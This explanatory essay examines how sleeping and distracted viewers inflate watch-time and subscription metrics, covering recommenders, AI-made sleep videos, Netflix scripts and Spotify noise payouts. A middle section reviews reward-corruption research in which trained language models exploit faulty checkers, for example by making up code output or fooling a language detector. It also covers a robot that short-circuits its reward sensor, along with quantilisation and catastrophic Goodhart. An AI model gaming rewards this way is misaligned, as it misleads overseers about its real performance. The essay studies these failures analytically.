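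The average estimate of $\lambda$ was 0.18, which means that someone who has stopped valuing a service takes between five and six months, on average, to reconsider it. The researchers then simulated ten years of subscriptions and compared the results with a case in which everyone reconsidered every month. Inattention raised revenue by 87% on average, with a range of 14% to 230% across services. At a service with the average increase, a little under half of revenue (87/187) comes from subscribers who would have left if they had been paying attention. At the most affected service, the share is about 70%.

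The same records fit a different explanation, in which subscribers know what they are paying for but find it too much trouble to cancel. Under that model, inertia raised revenue by 120% on average. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the more important cause, but they call their evidence circumstantial. The distinction matters for regulators, because they can make cancelling easier, but subscribers who forget may need reminders. It matters less for interpreting retention, because under either explanation many people stay with a service they no longer consider worth its price.

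The model is based on the assumption that everyone makes a deliberate decision when their card changes, but some people who leave may want the service and not get round to entering the new number. This would make inattention look more profitable than it is. The estimate could also be too low, because some companies can update card details automatically, so the customer has no decision to make. When Einav and colleagues allowed for such updates, the estimated effect on revenue grew.

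The payment data didn't show whether anyone used the services, and it covered only people who had already signed up. A newspaper experiment helps fill both of these larger gaps.

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, worked with a large European newspaper that showed trial offers to about 1.4 million readers who reached its paywall in 2018. Some trials became paid subscriptions automatically. Others ended unless the reader renewed with one click on a link in an email. The researchers followed subscriptions for about 20 months.

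More than half of the people who stayed subscribed through automatic renewal didn't visit the newspaper's website at all after the trial. The automatic renewal group viewed 62% fewer pages on average than people who had actively chosen to renew. The browsing data covered only about two weeks after the trial, so a few of those who didn't visit may have been on holiday or come back later. Both groups would count as equally successful in a retention figure.

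Retention was also a misleading measure of which offer worked better. Among readers who took a trial, the conversion rate to a paid subscription was 1,200% higher with automatic renewal. But when the offer renewed automatically, 35% fewer readers subscribed during the trial period, and the newspaper gained 23% fewer subscribers over the whole period. Data on trial users alone would have left out the readers whom the offer put off. Automatic renewal brought in slightly more money at first, but by month 16 the difference in total revenue was no longer statistically significant.

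### When doing nothing saves effort

Defaults also help people who do want to continue. Someone watching the fourth episode of a thriller gains nothing from having to find the remote, and few subscribers would want to re-enter a card number every month. One participant in the Netflix experiment explained the appeal of autoplay by saying, "I will end the episodes when I want to." For this viewer, continuing is a choice because stopping is always possible.

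In *Default viewing*, Johnson, Lobato and Scarlata (2025) draw on interviews and surveys in Britain and Australia. They separate technical defaults, such as the screen a television shows when it starts, from behavioural ones, such as always opening the same channel guide. One man they visited went straight to the guide every time because, he said, "It just makes it easy for me." Johnson and colleagues see such routines as shortcuts that people learn in order to avoid constant decisions, and argue that defaulting may be an active choice to limit choices.

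This is a good defence of habit, but it applies less well to autoplay. The man with the channel guide presses the same buttons each evening, so he is awake and in the room, and his log records something he did. An episode that starts by itself doesn't require the viewer to do anything, or even to be awake or in the room. Johnson and colleagues also cite research in which only 5% of Microsoft Word users changed its default settings. When so few people change a default, leaving it alone is weak evidence that they prefer it.

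To separate saved effort from inattention, researchers could make continuing easier without making it automatic. In the example of the 100 viewers, they could turn autoplay off and let people start the next episode with a spoken word. The fan under the blanket would use it, but the sleeper would not. If viewing returned almost to its level under autoplay, most of the lost minutes had come from people avoiding effort. If it stayed low, sleep, absence and indifference would be more likely explanations. Schaffner said in the University of Chicago's *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay* that five seconds is hardly enough time for viewers to reconsider why they came. But testing a longer countdown would be less informative, because a sleeping viewer would let sixty seconds run out too.

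Another kind of evidence is what people choose before the default takes effect. Fewer newspaper readers accepted trial offers that included automatic renewal, which suggests they did not see it mainly as a convenience. Miller and colleagues calculated that it discouraged readers about as much as adding €4 to the price of the trial. Cancelling required a phone call, a letter, an email or a message through the website, so people might resist automatic renewal less if a service had a simple cancel button. No comparable experiment has measured what viewers would pay to have autoplay or to avoid it.

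Even a viewer who deliberately turns autoplay on has approved only the setting. They may like having another episode start by itself but dislike that episode or sleep through it. Autoplay can therefore be good for viewers while making their viewing logs worse evidence of what they like.

Services can reduce this problem by recording how each play began. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which reports an experiment on Netflix, sorts plays into those that came from recommendations, searches, saved titles and the continuation of earlier viewing. To test whether people relied more on recommendations, it counts only the first play in each session, because later plays might simply have followed on from it. This excludes episodes that ran while someone slept, but also later episodes that viewers chose to watch. Another option is to keep the later plays but give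 them less weight.

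## When inattention misleads a learning system

Unattended play inflates recorded watch time, but this does not always change what a service recommends. If sleeping viewers add the same amount to every video, the best video still ranks first. The ranking can be wrong when they add more to some videos than to others, and collecting more data then only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

Suppose a service ranks videos by average watch time. For video $i$, let $s_i$ be the share of plays that are unattended, $a_i$ the average length of an attended play in minutes, and $b_i$ the average length of an unattended one. The average in the log is

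$$m_i = (1-s_i)\,a_i + s_i\,b_i.$$

The ranking ought to follow $a_i$, but the log yields only $m_i$. If two videos A and B have the same $s$ and the same $b$, the unattended minutes cancel:

$$m_A - m_B = (1-s)(a_A - a_B).$$

The gap between the videos shrinks, but the better one stays ahead as long as someone is awake. If $s$ or $b$ differs between the videos, the unattended minutes no longer cancel, and the worse video can overtake the better one.

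### A worked example

Two hypothetical videos have 1,000 viewers each. Everyone watches video A for 10 minutes. Most viewers dislike video B, and 900 leave after 2 minutes, but the other 100 fall asleep and leave it running for 300 minutes.

| | Attended plays | Unattended plays | Average in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 1,000 of 10 minutes | None | 10 minutes |
| Video B | 900 of 2 minutes | 100 of 300 minutes | 31.8 minutes |
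| Video A with the same sleepers | 900 of 10 minutes | 100 of 300 minutes | 39 minutes |

B beats A by more than three to one. It would still win with fewer than 100 sleepers, because it overtakes A once they make up 2.7% of its audience. If A has the same sleepers as B, A leads by 7.2 minutes, which is the correct order.

Those sleepers still do some harm. Each one adds 300 minutes, so the averages depend heavily on how many happen to turn up in a sample. The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error. Single plays vary with a standard deviation of about 87 minutes for A and 89 for B, so A's lead reaches two standard errors when

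$$7.2 = 2\sqrt{\frac{87^2 + 89^2}{n}},$$

which gives $n$ of about 1,200 plays of each video. With 1,000 plays each, B would still finish ahead by luck about one time in thirty. Without sleepers, a handful of plays would have been enough to separate 10 minutes from 2.

More data solves that problem, but it does not help when only B has sleepers. B's false lead of 21.8 minutes is nearly eight standard errors after 1,000 plays and more than 240 after a million.

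Random error can also put videos with few plays at a lasting disadvantage. If 1,000 new videos get ten plays each, and each play has a 1% chance of running for 300 minutes because the viewer fell asleep, about 96 of the videos will get at least one such play. That raises their averages by nearly 30 minutes and probably fills the top of the ranking with them. Further plays would correct this, but a service that promotes only the top-ranked videos may never collect those plays for the others.

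Real services are unlikely to have equal values of $s$. Playback with the television off varied widely between publishers in the GroupM and iSpot study. Values of $b$ also differ, because playback continues for a sleeping viewer until the video or autoplay queue ends. If a tenth of viewers sleep through both videos, but A stops after 60 minutes and B after 300, A averages 15 minutes and B averages 31.8.

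This overlaps with *duration bias*, the tendency of longer items to get more watch time at the same level of interest, but awake viewers also produce duration bias. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) treats them as separate problems and reports evidence of both in public data from the video app Kuaishou. It uses "noisy watching" for time people spend on videos they do not like. A common correction for duration bias divides watch time by the video's length, but a sleeping viewer usually plays the whole video and so scores 100%.

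### Errors that slow training and errors that redirect it

Research on language models has reached a similar distinction between even and uneven error. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model answers a problem and an automatic checker gives the answer a reward of 1 or 0. Checkers make mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found that in a simplified model of this training the outcome depends on a single quantity:

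$$J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{good answer}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{bad answer}).$$

When $J$ is positive, training reaches the same accuracy as it would with a perfect checker but takes longer. When $J$ is zero the model learns nothing, and when it is negative the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues saw the same boundary when they added artificial errors to the rewards while training a small language model to write Python code.

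Their result can be applied to viewers, although they did not do so. Suppose a service gives a reward of 1 whenever a play reaches the end. Awake viewers finish 30% of good videos and 10% of bad ones, while sleeping viewers finish everything. If viewers are asleep for a tenth of the plays of both good and bad videos, the reward rates are 37% for good videos and 19% for bad ones. $J$, the rate for good videos minus the rate for bad ones, falls only from 0.20 to 0.18. If viewers are instead asleep for 30% of the plays of bad videos and none of the plays of good ones, the rates are 30% for good videos and 37% for bad ones. $J$ is then −0.07, and training favours the bad videos.

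The rates can also change during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models on sums with several decimal numbers. With a perfect checker, the models improved from about 20% correct to 90%. The researchers then introduced different errors into the checker:

| Error in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
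| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Accuracy stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to nearly zero |

The two words had different effects because of the habits that went with them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and mostly continued to reason correctly, while one rewarded for "python" began writing code that it could not run and made up the output.

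The error rate at the start of training did not predict these results. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at first but did more harm, probably because it pushed the model's answers consistently too high or too low. A service that knows only that 5% of its plays are unattended therefore knows little about the damage. It also needs to know which videos get more of those plays, and whether recommending these videos more often will produce more unattended plays. For example, if a recommender learns that slow documentaries do well at midnight, it could show more of them then, which would raise $s$.

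Sleeping viewers also produce the more harmful kind of error, because they mostly add undeserved reward. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), a study of models that supply their own rewards, found that too much reward did far more damage than too little, even when the total amount of error was the same. This fits the results of Egashira and colleagues, whose models could recover even when correct answers were rejected at very high rates. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Both models still improved at the math problems after one learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

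An inflated score can do harm even if it isn't the highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall around a poor output that scores above the current average but below the best output. By the same reasoning, a recommender might spend a long time promoting video B even if the catalogue contains a better video with a higher score.

### The corrupt-reward model

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) sets out a general model of learning from wrong rewards. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The problem is how a system can learn to do what its designers want when some of its rewards are false.

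The model starts from a standard description of reinforcement learning. An *agent*, the system that learns, moves between *states*, or situations, by taking actions. Each state $s$ (a different use of the letter from the share above) has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues add a *corruption function* $C$, the rule that turns true reward into observed reward in each state:

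$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In most states the function changes nothing. In the shower it turns every true reward into 1.

They measure performance by *regret*, the true reward that an agent gives up compared with the best possible agent, one that knows all the true rewards. If $G(\pi)$ is the total true reward that an agent collects by following the policy $\pi$, its regret is

$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} G(\pi') - G(\pi).$$

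The two videos fit this model if playing A and playing B are two states and the true reward is attended minutes per play. For A, the true and observed rewards are both 10. For B, the true reward is 1.8, ignoring anything the sleepers saw before dozing off, and the corruption function raises the observed reward to 31.8. (Dividing all the rewards by 300 would put them between 0 and 1.) A service that shows B instead of A to 1,000 people gains 21,800 logged minutes but loses 8,200 attended minutes, and this loss is its regret.

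B's inflated score adds regret when it leads the service to show B to people who are awake and would have preferred A. Playing a video to someone who is already asleep need not add any, because they would not have watched anything else either.

In the model, the agent always observes its state, but a streaming service does not know whether its viewer is awake. The mapping therefore uses videos as the states and averages each reward over sleeping and waking viewers. Everitt and colleagues list hidden states as an open question.

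### Why the log alone cannot settle the matter

Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for this model. If the true rewards could be anything and the corruption could take any form, every policy does badly in some possible world, with a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. For example, in one world B's overnight viewers are asleep and A's viewers are watching. In its mirror image, B's viewers are watching all night and A's have left the room. Both worlds produce the same log, so an agent that learns from the log behaves the same way in both.

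Suppose the agent collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world. It then collects $t-G$ in the mirror world. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could get in the first world, so that the highest total in the mirror world is $t-m$. The agent's regrets in the two worlds add up to

$$(M-G) + \big[(t-m)-(t-G)\big] = M-m.$$

At least one of the two regrets is therefore $(M-m)/2$ or more. Since $M-m$ is the regret of the worst possible policy, choosing the world where $M-m$ is largest gives the theorem.

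The theorem applies to an agent that knows nothing about how its rewards go wrong, but services do know something about this. For example, they have good reason to doubt that most people leave the room during a ten-minute video while the overnight audience watches closely. This knowledge comes from sources outside the log, such as cameras in people's homes.

Everitt and colleagues then assume that certain states are safe from corruption and that at most $q$ of the other, risky states are corrupt. They reject the assumption that every observed reward is close to the true one, because it fails in their examples, as it does for sleepers. To make the task easier still, they assume that the agent can reach any state, can stay where it likes, and has plenty of good states to choose from. At least half of the risky states, for instance, must have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

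Even this is not enough for two natural kinds of agent. One maximises observed reward. The other uses observed rewards only as evidence about true rewards and maximises its estimate of those. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which both have an average regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of risky states. With 100 such states, the average regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

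The careful agent fails because it has no way to distinguish corrupt states from others. After exploring, it settles on the state with the most promising observed reward, and in some possible world that state is corrupt. A service can fail in the same way even if it treats watch time only as evidence of interest, which is a common defence of the measure. It can interpret its logs cautiously and still choose the wrong videos if it has no way to find out which records are false. These are worst cases, though, and a service with good outside information about sleep could do much better.

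### Checking one situation from another

The agents in these results learn about a state only by being in it. The robot gets readings about the shower only while it is standing there, so nothing ever contradicts the false reading. Watch time has the same weakness, because when a video plays overnight, the only record is that it played.

Everitt and colleagues show that feedback from other situations can remove this obstacle. They call the arrangement *decoupled* reinforcement learning. An agent can learn the true reward of every state if each one meets at least one of two conditions:

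- The agent can observe its reward from a state that is known to be safe.
- The agent can observe its reward from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the largest number that could be corrupt.

The second condition works by majority vote. If at most two states give false readings, five observations are enough, because at least three will be correct. Once the careful agent can learn the true rewards this way, its average regret falls towards zero over time.

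A survey sent the next morning would be feedback of this kind, because the person would be awake when answering questions about the night. So would an occasional careful evaluation by a human supervisor, which Everitt and colleagues consider one of the more promising sources. But they warn that the conditions suit faulty sensors better than human misjudgement, because a false reading has to depend on where the agent is when it observes, not on what it is observing. A person who slept through the last three episodes may be no better at judging them the next morning.

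Adding more records of the same kind may not help either. If autoplay inflates the logs from a television, a tablet and a games console, all three observations are corrupt, which raises $q$ and therefore the number of observations required.

Egashira and colleagues tested a practical version of this idea by replacing their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker in one of every ten training steps fixed most of the damage in runs that had stalled. In the run that had collapsed, this schedule only slowed the collapse, and the researchers had to use the perfect checker every second step to prevent it. In most cases the models also kept the behavior that triggered false rewards and learned to combine it with correct answers. If recommenders behave similarly, occasional checks could improve their recommendations but leave them still favoring videos that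 people sleep through.

### Quantilisation

Where such checks are unavailable, an agent can make itself harder to mislead by optimising less. Jessica Taylor proposed this approach, *quantilisation*, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilising agent chooses at random from a group of high-scoring options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it as an error-tolerant alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring option. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap containing one rotten apple. A random choice is probably safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might end with the rotten one.

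In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and picks one at random. Their assumptions guarantee that at least a share $1-\delta$ of all the states qualify. If at most $q$ out of $N$ states are corrupt, the agent's expected true reward is therefore at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

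A higher threshold means better options but fewer of them, so corrupt states could make up a larger share of the list. The best compromise is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/N}$, which limits the average regret to

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/N}\right)^2.$$

If sleeping viewers inflate the scores of 10 videos in a catalogue of 1,000, the threshold is 0.9. At least 100 videos pass it, at most 10 of those have corrupt scores, and regret is at most 0.19. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring video could have a regret close to 1 in the same catalogue.

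Everitt and colleagues also ran a simulation on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and up to four good tiles had a true reward of 0.9. A standard learning algorithm spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and received a true reward of about 0.01 per step. With four good tiles, quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, but individual runs varied widely because each agent stayed on the tile it had picked. With one good tile and a strict threshold, they averaged 0.05.

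The method therefore depends on good options being much more common than corrupt ones that score as highly, which may not hold for watch time. If 300 minutes counts as a reward of 1, video A's ten minutes count as 0.03. A threshold low enough to include A guarantees almost nothing, and a high one leaves only the videos people sleep through. Real channels made for sleepers make this worse by adding more such videos. *Embedded Agency* raises the related question of where a trustworthy group of options would come from.

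Random choice also reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weakening optimisation restricts everything an agent does and is probably not worth the loss of performance. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the size of the loss varies. In a boat-racing game where an agent scored points by circling a lagoon instead of finishing, circling earned only about 20% more than winning would have, so a quantilising agent would lose little. A service that stopped pursuing overnight sessions might lose a large part of its logged minutes, even if few people were awake for them.

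### Rewards with heavy tails

A few enormous errors can be worse than many small ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines this possibility in chatbot training. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Developers often train a chatbot to get high scores from a reward model while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. They hope that the reward model's mistakes will be small near that starting point. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far a new probability distribution $P$ has moved from an old one $Q$:

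$$D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Kwa and colleagues write the observed reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. Whether the KL penalty helps depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. If the observed reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can make its average score arbitrarily high while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small, by producing extremely high scores on very rare occasions.

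Suppose, for example, that the chance that a session exceeds $x$ minutes is $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1. The average session is 2 minutes, and only one in a million passes 1,000. Suppose a policy change then gives each session a chance of $10/t$ of exceeding some high threshold $t$. The average rises to about 22 minutes whatever the threshold. The table compares the KL divergence of this change with that of the same change to an exponential distribution, which has a light tail and also starts with an average of 2 minutes.

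| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 minutes | 1% | 0.082 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 minutes | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 5.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in score incurs a smaller penalty as the sessions become more extreme. With the exponential distribution, the penalty hardly changes. If errors cause the heavy tail, the high scores may bring no more true value than the original policy did. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error and the true value are instead light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can raise the true value without limit.

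The two open-source reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open-source reward models as light-tailed, so they created heavy tails artificially for some experiments. They propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare events more strongly. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 at both thresholds, so the penalty on the extreme policy is no longer small. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average score finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, it also kept the observed and true rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

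### Whether overnight sessions fit

Kwa and colleagues did not study video, so applying their result to overnight sessions is an inference, as are the calculations that follow. Taken literally, the theorem doesn't apply, because a heavy tail has to continue forever and a night of playback ends when the queue runs out or someone turns off the television. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

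Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a limit for the bounded case. If no session can last longer than $L$ minutes, changing the policy can raise the average by at most

$$L\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}.$$

For sessions of up to 300 minutes and a KL divergence of 0.0013, that comes to less than 8 minutes. The heavy-tailed example gained 20 minutes at the same divergence, and a more extreme version could have gained any amount.

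A limit of 300 minutes still allows large errors when ordinary plays last five. Suppose 1% of plays run overnight and reach the limit, and a new policy raises that share to 10%. The logged average rises from about 8 minutes to 34.5, while attended minutes fall slightly, and the KL divergence is only 0.14. Kwa and colleagues allow for such cases in a footnote, calling a bounded reward "effectively heavy-tailed" if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well within its range. Overnight sessions may fit that description, but nobody has published the distribution of their lengths, which is needed to check.

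The training method also matters. YouTube's 2016 ranking model, for example, sorted videos by expected watch time, which differs from training a chatbot with a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a simpler procedure, closer to ranking, that keeps only options whose observed reward passes a high threshold. When errors are heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually leaves options that are no better than average. This result requires errors to be independent of true value, and errors caused by sleeping viewers probably aren't. If dull videos send more people to sleep, selecting for watch time could favour videos that are worse than average.

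A ranking also depends on each video's average rather than on single sessions. Over many plays, a few extremely long sessions matter less, but videos still differ in how often people sleep through them and for how long. In the two-video example, the worse video ranks higher even without a heavy tail, since every session lasts 300 minutes or less.

Counting at most two hours of any session would reduce this error, but someone who slept through those two hours would get the same top score as someone who watched a two-hour film attentively. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, define a heavy tail for bounded rewards as a large share of scores near the maximum, so if many sleepers reach the two-hour limit, the scores have a very heavy tail. Hsu and colleagues recommend more cautious selection in such cases, because a reward model's errors can be worst among the highest scores.

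## Content made for people who are asleep or distracted

When a service ranks videos by minutes played and shares its advertising income with uploaders, a video can earn money without anyone paying attention to it. Producers then have a reason to make videos that people leave playing while asleep or distracted. Some of these videos are useful because people can ignore them, and others are poor but keep playing because a sleeping person can't turn them off, yet the playback logs look much the same.

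### Six-hour history videos

Adavia Davis, a 22-year-old with five active YouTube channels, told *Fortune* that his viewers are often asleep. His most lucrative channel offers "history to sleep to" documentaries that run for up to six hours. *This 22-year-old college dropout* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Davis's team generates the scripts and images with Claude and the narration with ElevenLabs software. A program that his business partner built automates nearly every step, and a finished video can cost as little as $60.

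Davis said that his network brings in $40,000 to $60,000 a month and costs about $6,500 a month to run. Roytburg checked payment records, which pointed to gross revenue of roughly $700,000 a year. These totals include channels with Minecraft videos, funny animals and celebrity gossip, so they don't show how much he earns from sleeping viewers. Long videos are appealing because one person who sleeps through a six-hour video adds 360 minutes of watch time, as much as 36 people who each watch a ten-minute video to the end.

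"I do everything in my power to trick watch time," Davis said, because watch time is what earns him money. The tricks he described only work on viewers who are awake. In compilations, he sometimes flashes a spider on the screen for a split second so that people rewind to check what they saw. In short clips, he has misspelled words so that people pause to correct him. A sleep video can accumulate watch time without these tricks if it is long and doesn't wake anyone.

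### From one night of autoplay to a full home page

404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube* describes a reporter who falls asleep to YouTube most nights. At around three one morning, the reporter woke up because an AI narrator had got stuck on a syllable. Autoplay had started a two-hour video about medieval peasants from Sleepless Historian, a channel the reporter had never seen. The video had 2.3 million views. The reporter took out the headphones and went back to sleep. The next night, the YouTube home page was full of videos from Sleepless Historian and similar channels, almost all of them more than three hours long.

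In *I Found the Worst Sleep Hack in the World*, Gold describes a similar pair of nights. Gold tried a video of a robotic voice reading a meandering text, fell asleep in less than ten minutes, and found another such video in the YouTube app the next evening. However, Gold had chosen the first video out of curiosity, and used the second one too.

These accounts suggest a loop. Playback by sleeping viewers leads to recommendations, which bring in money and so attract more producers. Autoplay can then pick those producers' videos for other sleepers. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

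| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay starts an AI history video for a sleeping person | The 404 Media reporter woke up during one | Documented for one person |
| YouTube logs the playback as watch time | YouTube's published counting rules | Inferred, but likely |
| The playback leads YouTube to recommend similar videos | Two people found such videos the next night | Inferred |
| The videos earn money | Payment records for Davis's channels | Documented, but not the sleepers' share |
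| The earnings attract more producers | Accounts from Davis and a rival | Reported by producers |
| AI videos take viewers from human producers | Falling views on human channels | Inferred from timing |

The step from playback to recommendation matters most and is the least certain. YouTube has not published how much weight it gives to minutes played overnight. The reporter had been choosing history videos at bedtime for years, so the home page might have filled with these channels without any unattended play. An outsider could test this by giving two new accounts identical histories, playing a Sleepless Historian video all night on one and stopping it after ten minutes on the other, then comparing their home pages the next evening.

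Producers say the supply of these videos has grown quickly. Davis thinks his biggest career mistake was a promotional video showing how he made his sleep documentaries, because he saw scores of copycats within days. The French Whisperer, who makes softly spoken history and science videos for sleep, told 404 Media that the number of fully AI-made rival channels had grown from a handful to dozens within a few months. Pete Kelly, whose channel History Time has 1.2 million subscribers, reads about 20 books for an average long video. He said other people can now do in a day what used to take six months, though often inaccurately.

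The French Whisperer's views fell by about 60% in six to twelve months, and the channel stopped gaining the 100 to 200 subscribers a day it had gained until 2024. The timing fits the arrival of the AI videos, but the French Whisperer acknowledged that it is hard to say why any channel shrinks. The channel had also been moving to podcasts and music apps, where 80% to 90% of its audience now is, which may explain part of the fall.

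YouTube's payment rules cover how producers make videos, not whether viewers are awake. YouTube can stop paying a whole channel if its videos are mass-produced or repetitive, but allows payment if an average viewer can clearly tell that the content differs from video to video. A channel that covers Pompeii in one video and the American frontier in the next might qualify. In July 2026, the company named three kinds of video that are ineligible for payment, including "generic or repetitive" ones. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026) described the change as clearer wording for existing rules.

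YouTube has also taken down large AI channels. International Business Times UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?* reported action against 16 that together had about 4.7 billion lifetime views. The channels it described made Dragon Ball videos and religious quizzes, not sleep documentaries. YouTube's *Fake engagement policy* bars uploaders from inflating their numbers by "serving up videos to unsuspecting viewers", but when autoplay starts a video for someone who is asleep, YouTube has chosen that video.

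### Scripts for viewers who are looking at their phones

Film and television makers say that Netflix has asked for stories that people can follow without watching the screen. Den of Geek's *Matt Damon Confirms What We Already Suspected About Netflix Movies* quotes the actor on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2026, where he was promoting a Netflix film, *The Rip*. He said Netflix asks for a big action scene in the first five minutes and suggests that it "wouldn't be terrible if you reiterated the plot three or four times". The early action is meant to stop people from leaving, and the repetition is for people who stay but look at their phones.

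Others had said this before Damon. According to The Irish Times (2026), the writer and director Justine Bateman said in 2023 that she had heard of showrunners being told their work "isn't second-screen enough". Her account is second-hand. Will Tavlin's essay in the magazine *n+1* on Netflix and "casual viewing" reported that executives asked screenwriters to have characters announce what they were doing.

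In Interaksyon's *‘Second-screen’ shows* (2025), Daphne Rena Idiz, a media researcher at the University of Toronto, reports more direct testimony from interviews with people who had worked on European Netflix productions. Two of them, under pseudonyms, recalled executives asking for shows that audiences could follow without looking. One said that Netflix labels some series "second-screen shows", and the other said that the company wanted writers to "both show and tell". The shows were for teenagers and young adults, whom the executives expected to be on TikTok while watching. Idiz did not try to find out how many productions Netflix makes this way.

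Netflix denies telling filmmakers to repeat the plot for distracted viewers. After a joke about the supposed policy at the 2026 Oscars, its film chairman, Dan Lin, told reporters "There's no such principle" and said that Netflix films and shows do not repeat their plots. Bela Bajaria, the chief content officer, called it "so offensive" to suggest that filmmakers would accept such a note, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Execs Deny Mandated Plot Repeats for Distracted Viewers*. Jinny Howe, the head of scripted series, joked that Bajaria is "kind of exposition police", according to No Film School's *Netflix Execs Want You To Know*.

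The denial and the testimony conflict less than they seem to, because a company with no general rule can still employ executives who give this advice on particular shows. Lin's statement that Netflix never repeats its plots is harder to reconcile with the interviews. Comparing scripts before and after executives' notes could help settle the disagreement, but nobody has published such a comparison.

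Writers also made allowances for distracted viewers long before streaming. Kulikov, in *Фоновое смотрение. Гнев или принятие?* ("Background viewing: anger or acceptance?"), describes how Russian television writers cater for a viewer who "watches with their back" while standing at the stove. A character can't answer an important question with just a nod, because a viewer making a sandwich will miss it. Kulikov is happy to add a spoken line at a turning point but calls repeating the plot three or four times madness, and has not seen the practice spread far through the industry.

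When a character says "yes" instead of nodding, a viewer who is cooking can follow the story more easily, but playback becomes a weaker sign of interest. A viewer who looks up from a phone and has lost the plot may rewind, pause or give up. One who can follow by ear has less reason to do any of these, so the log is more likely to show an uninterrupted play. If Netflix took such plays as evidence that audiences like explicit dialogue, it would commission more of it. That step is an inference, since the interviews show that Netflix expected distraction but not which data persuaded it. Idiz also raises the possibility that the writing causes the distraction, because it gives viewers so little to watch that they reach for their phones.

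### Rain, static and background playlists

Audio services have gone further than video services in setting a separate price for background playback. Most of them pay from a shared pool. As ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* explains, Spotify works out the payment for each *rights holder* (the owner of a set of recordings) from its share of all streams in a country:

$$\text{payment} = \text{pool} \times \frac{\text{streams of the holder's recordings}}{\text{all streams in that country}}.$$

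Under this formula, a recording of rain that plays all night takes money from musicians whose listeners are awake. The formula also made short tracks profitable. Spotify used to pay for a stream after 30 seconds whether the track was a song or noise, so uploaders cut noise into 30-second tracks and put them in playlists.

In 2024, Spotify began requiring noise tracks to be at least two minutes long to earn anything. Fortune (2023) reported that the rule covers white noise, nature sounds, machine noise, sound effects, silence and wordless ASMR (soft sounds that some people find relaxing). Spotify also said it would value noise streams at a fraction of music streams, but didn't specify the fraction. A source told Billboard (2023) that it was one fifth, which matches the 80% reduction given in *Spotify monetization eligibility and sales reports*, a help page from the music distributor Soundrop.

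The effect on one night of eight hours is large:

| What plays for eight hours | Paid streams | Equivalent in music streams |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in 30-second tracks, old rules | 960 | 960 |
| Noise in two-minute tracks, new rules | 240 | 48 |
| Songs of three and a half minutes | 137 | 137 |

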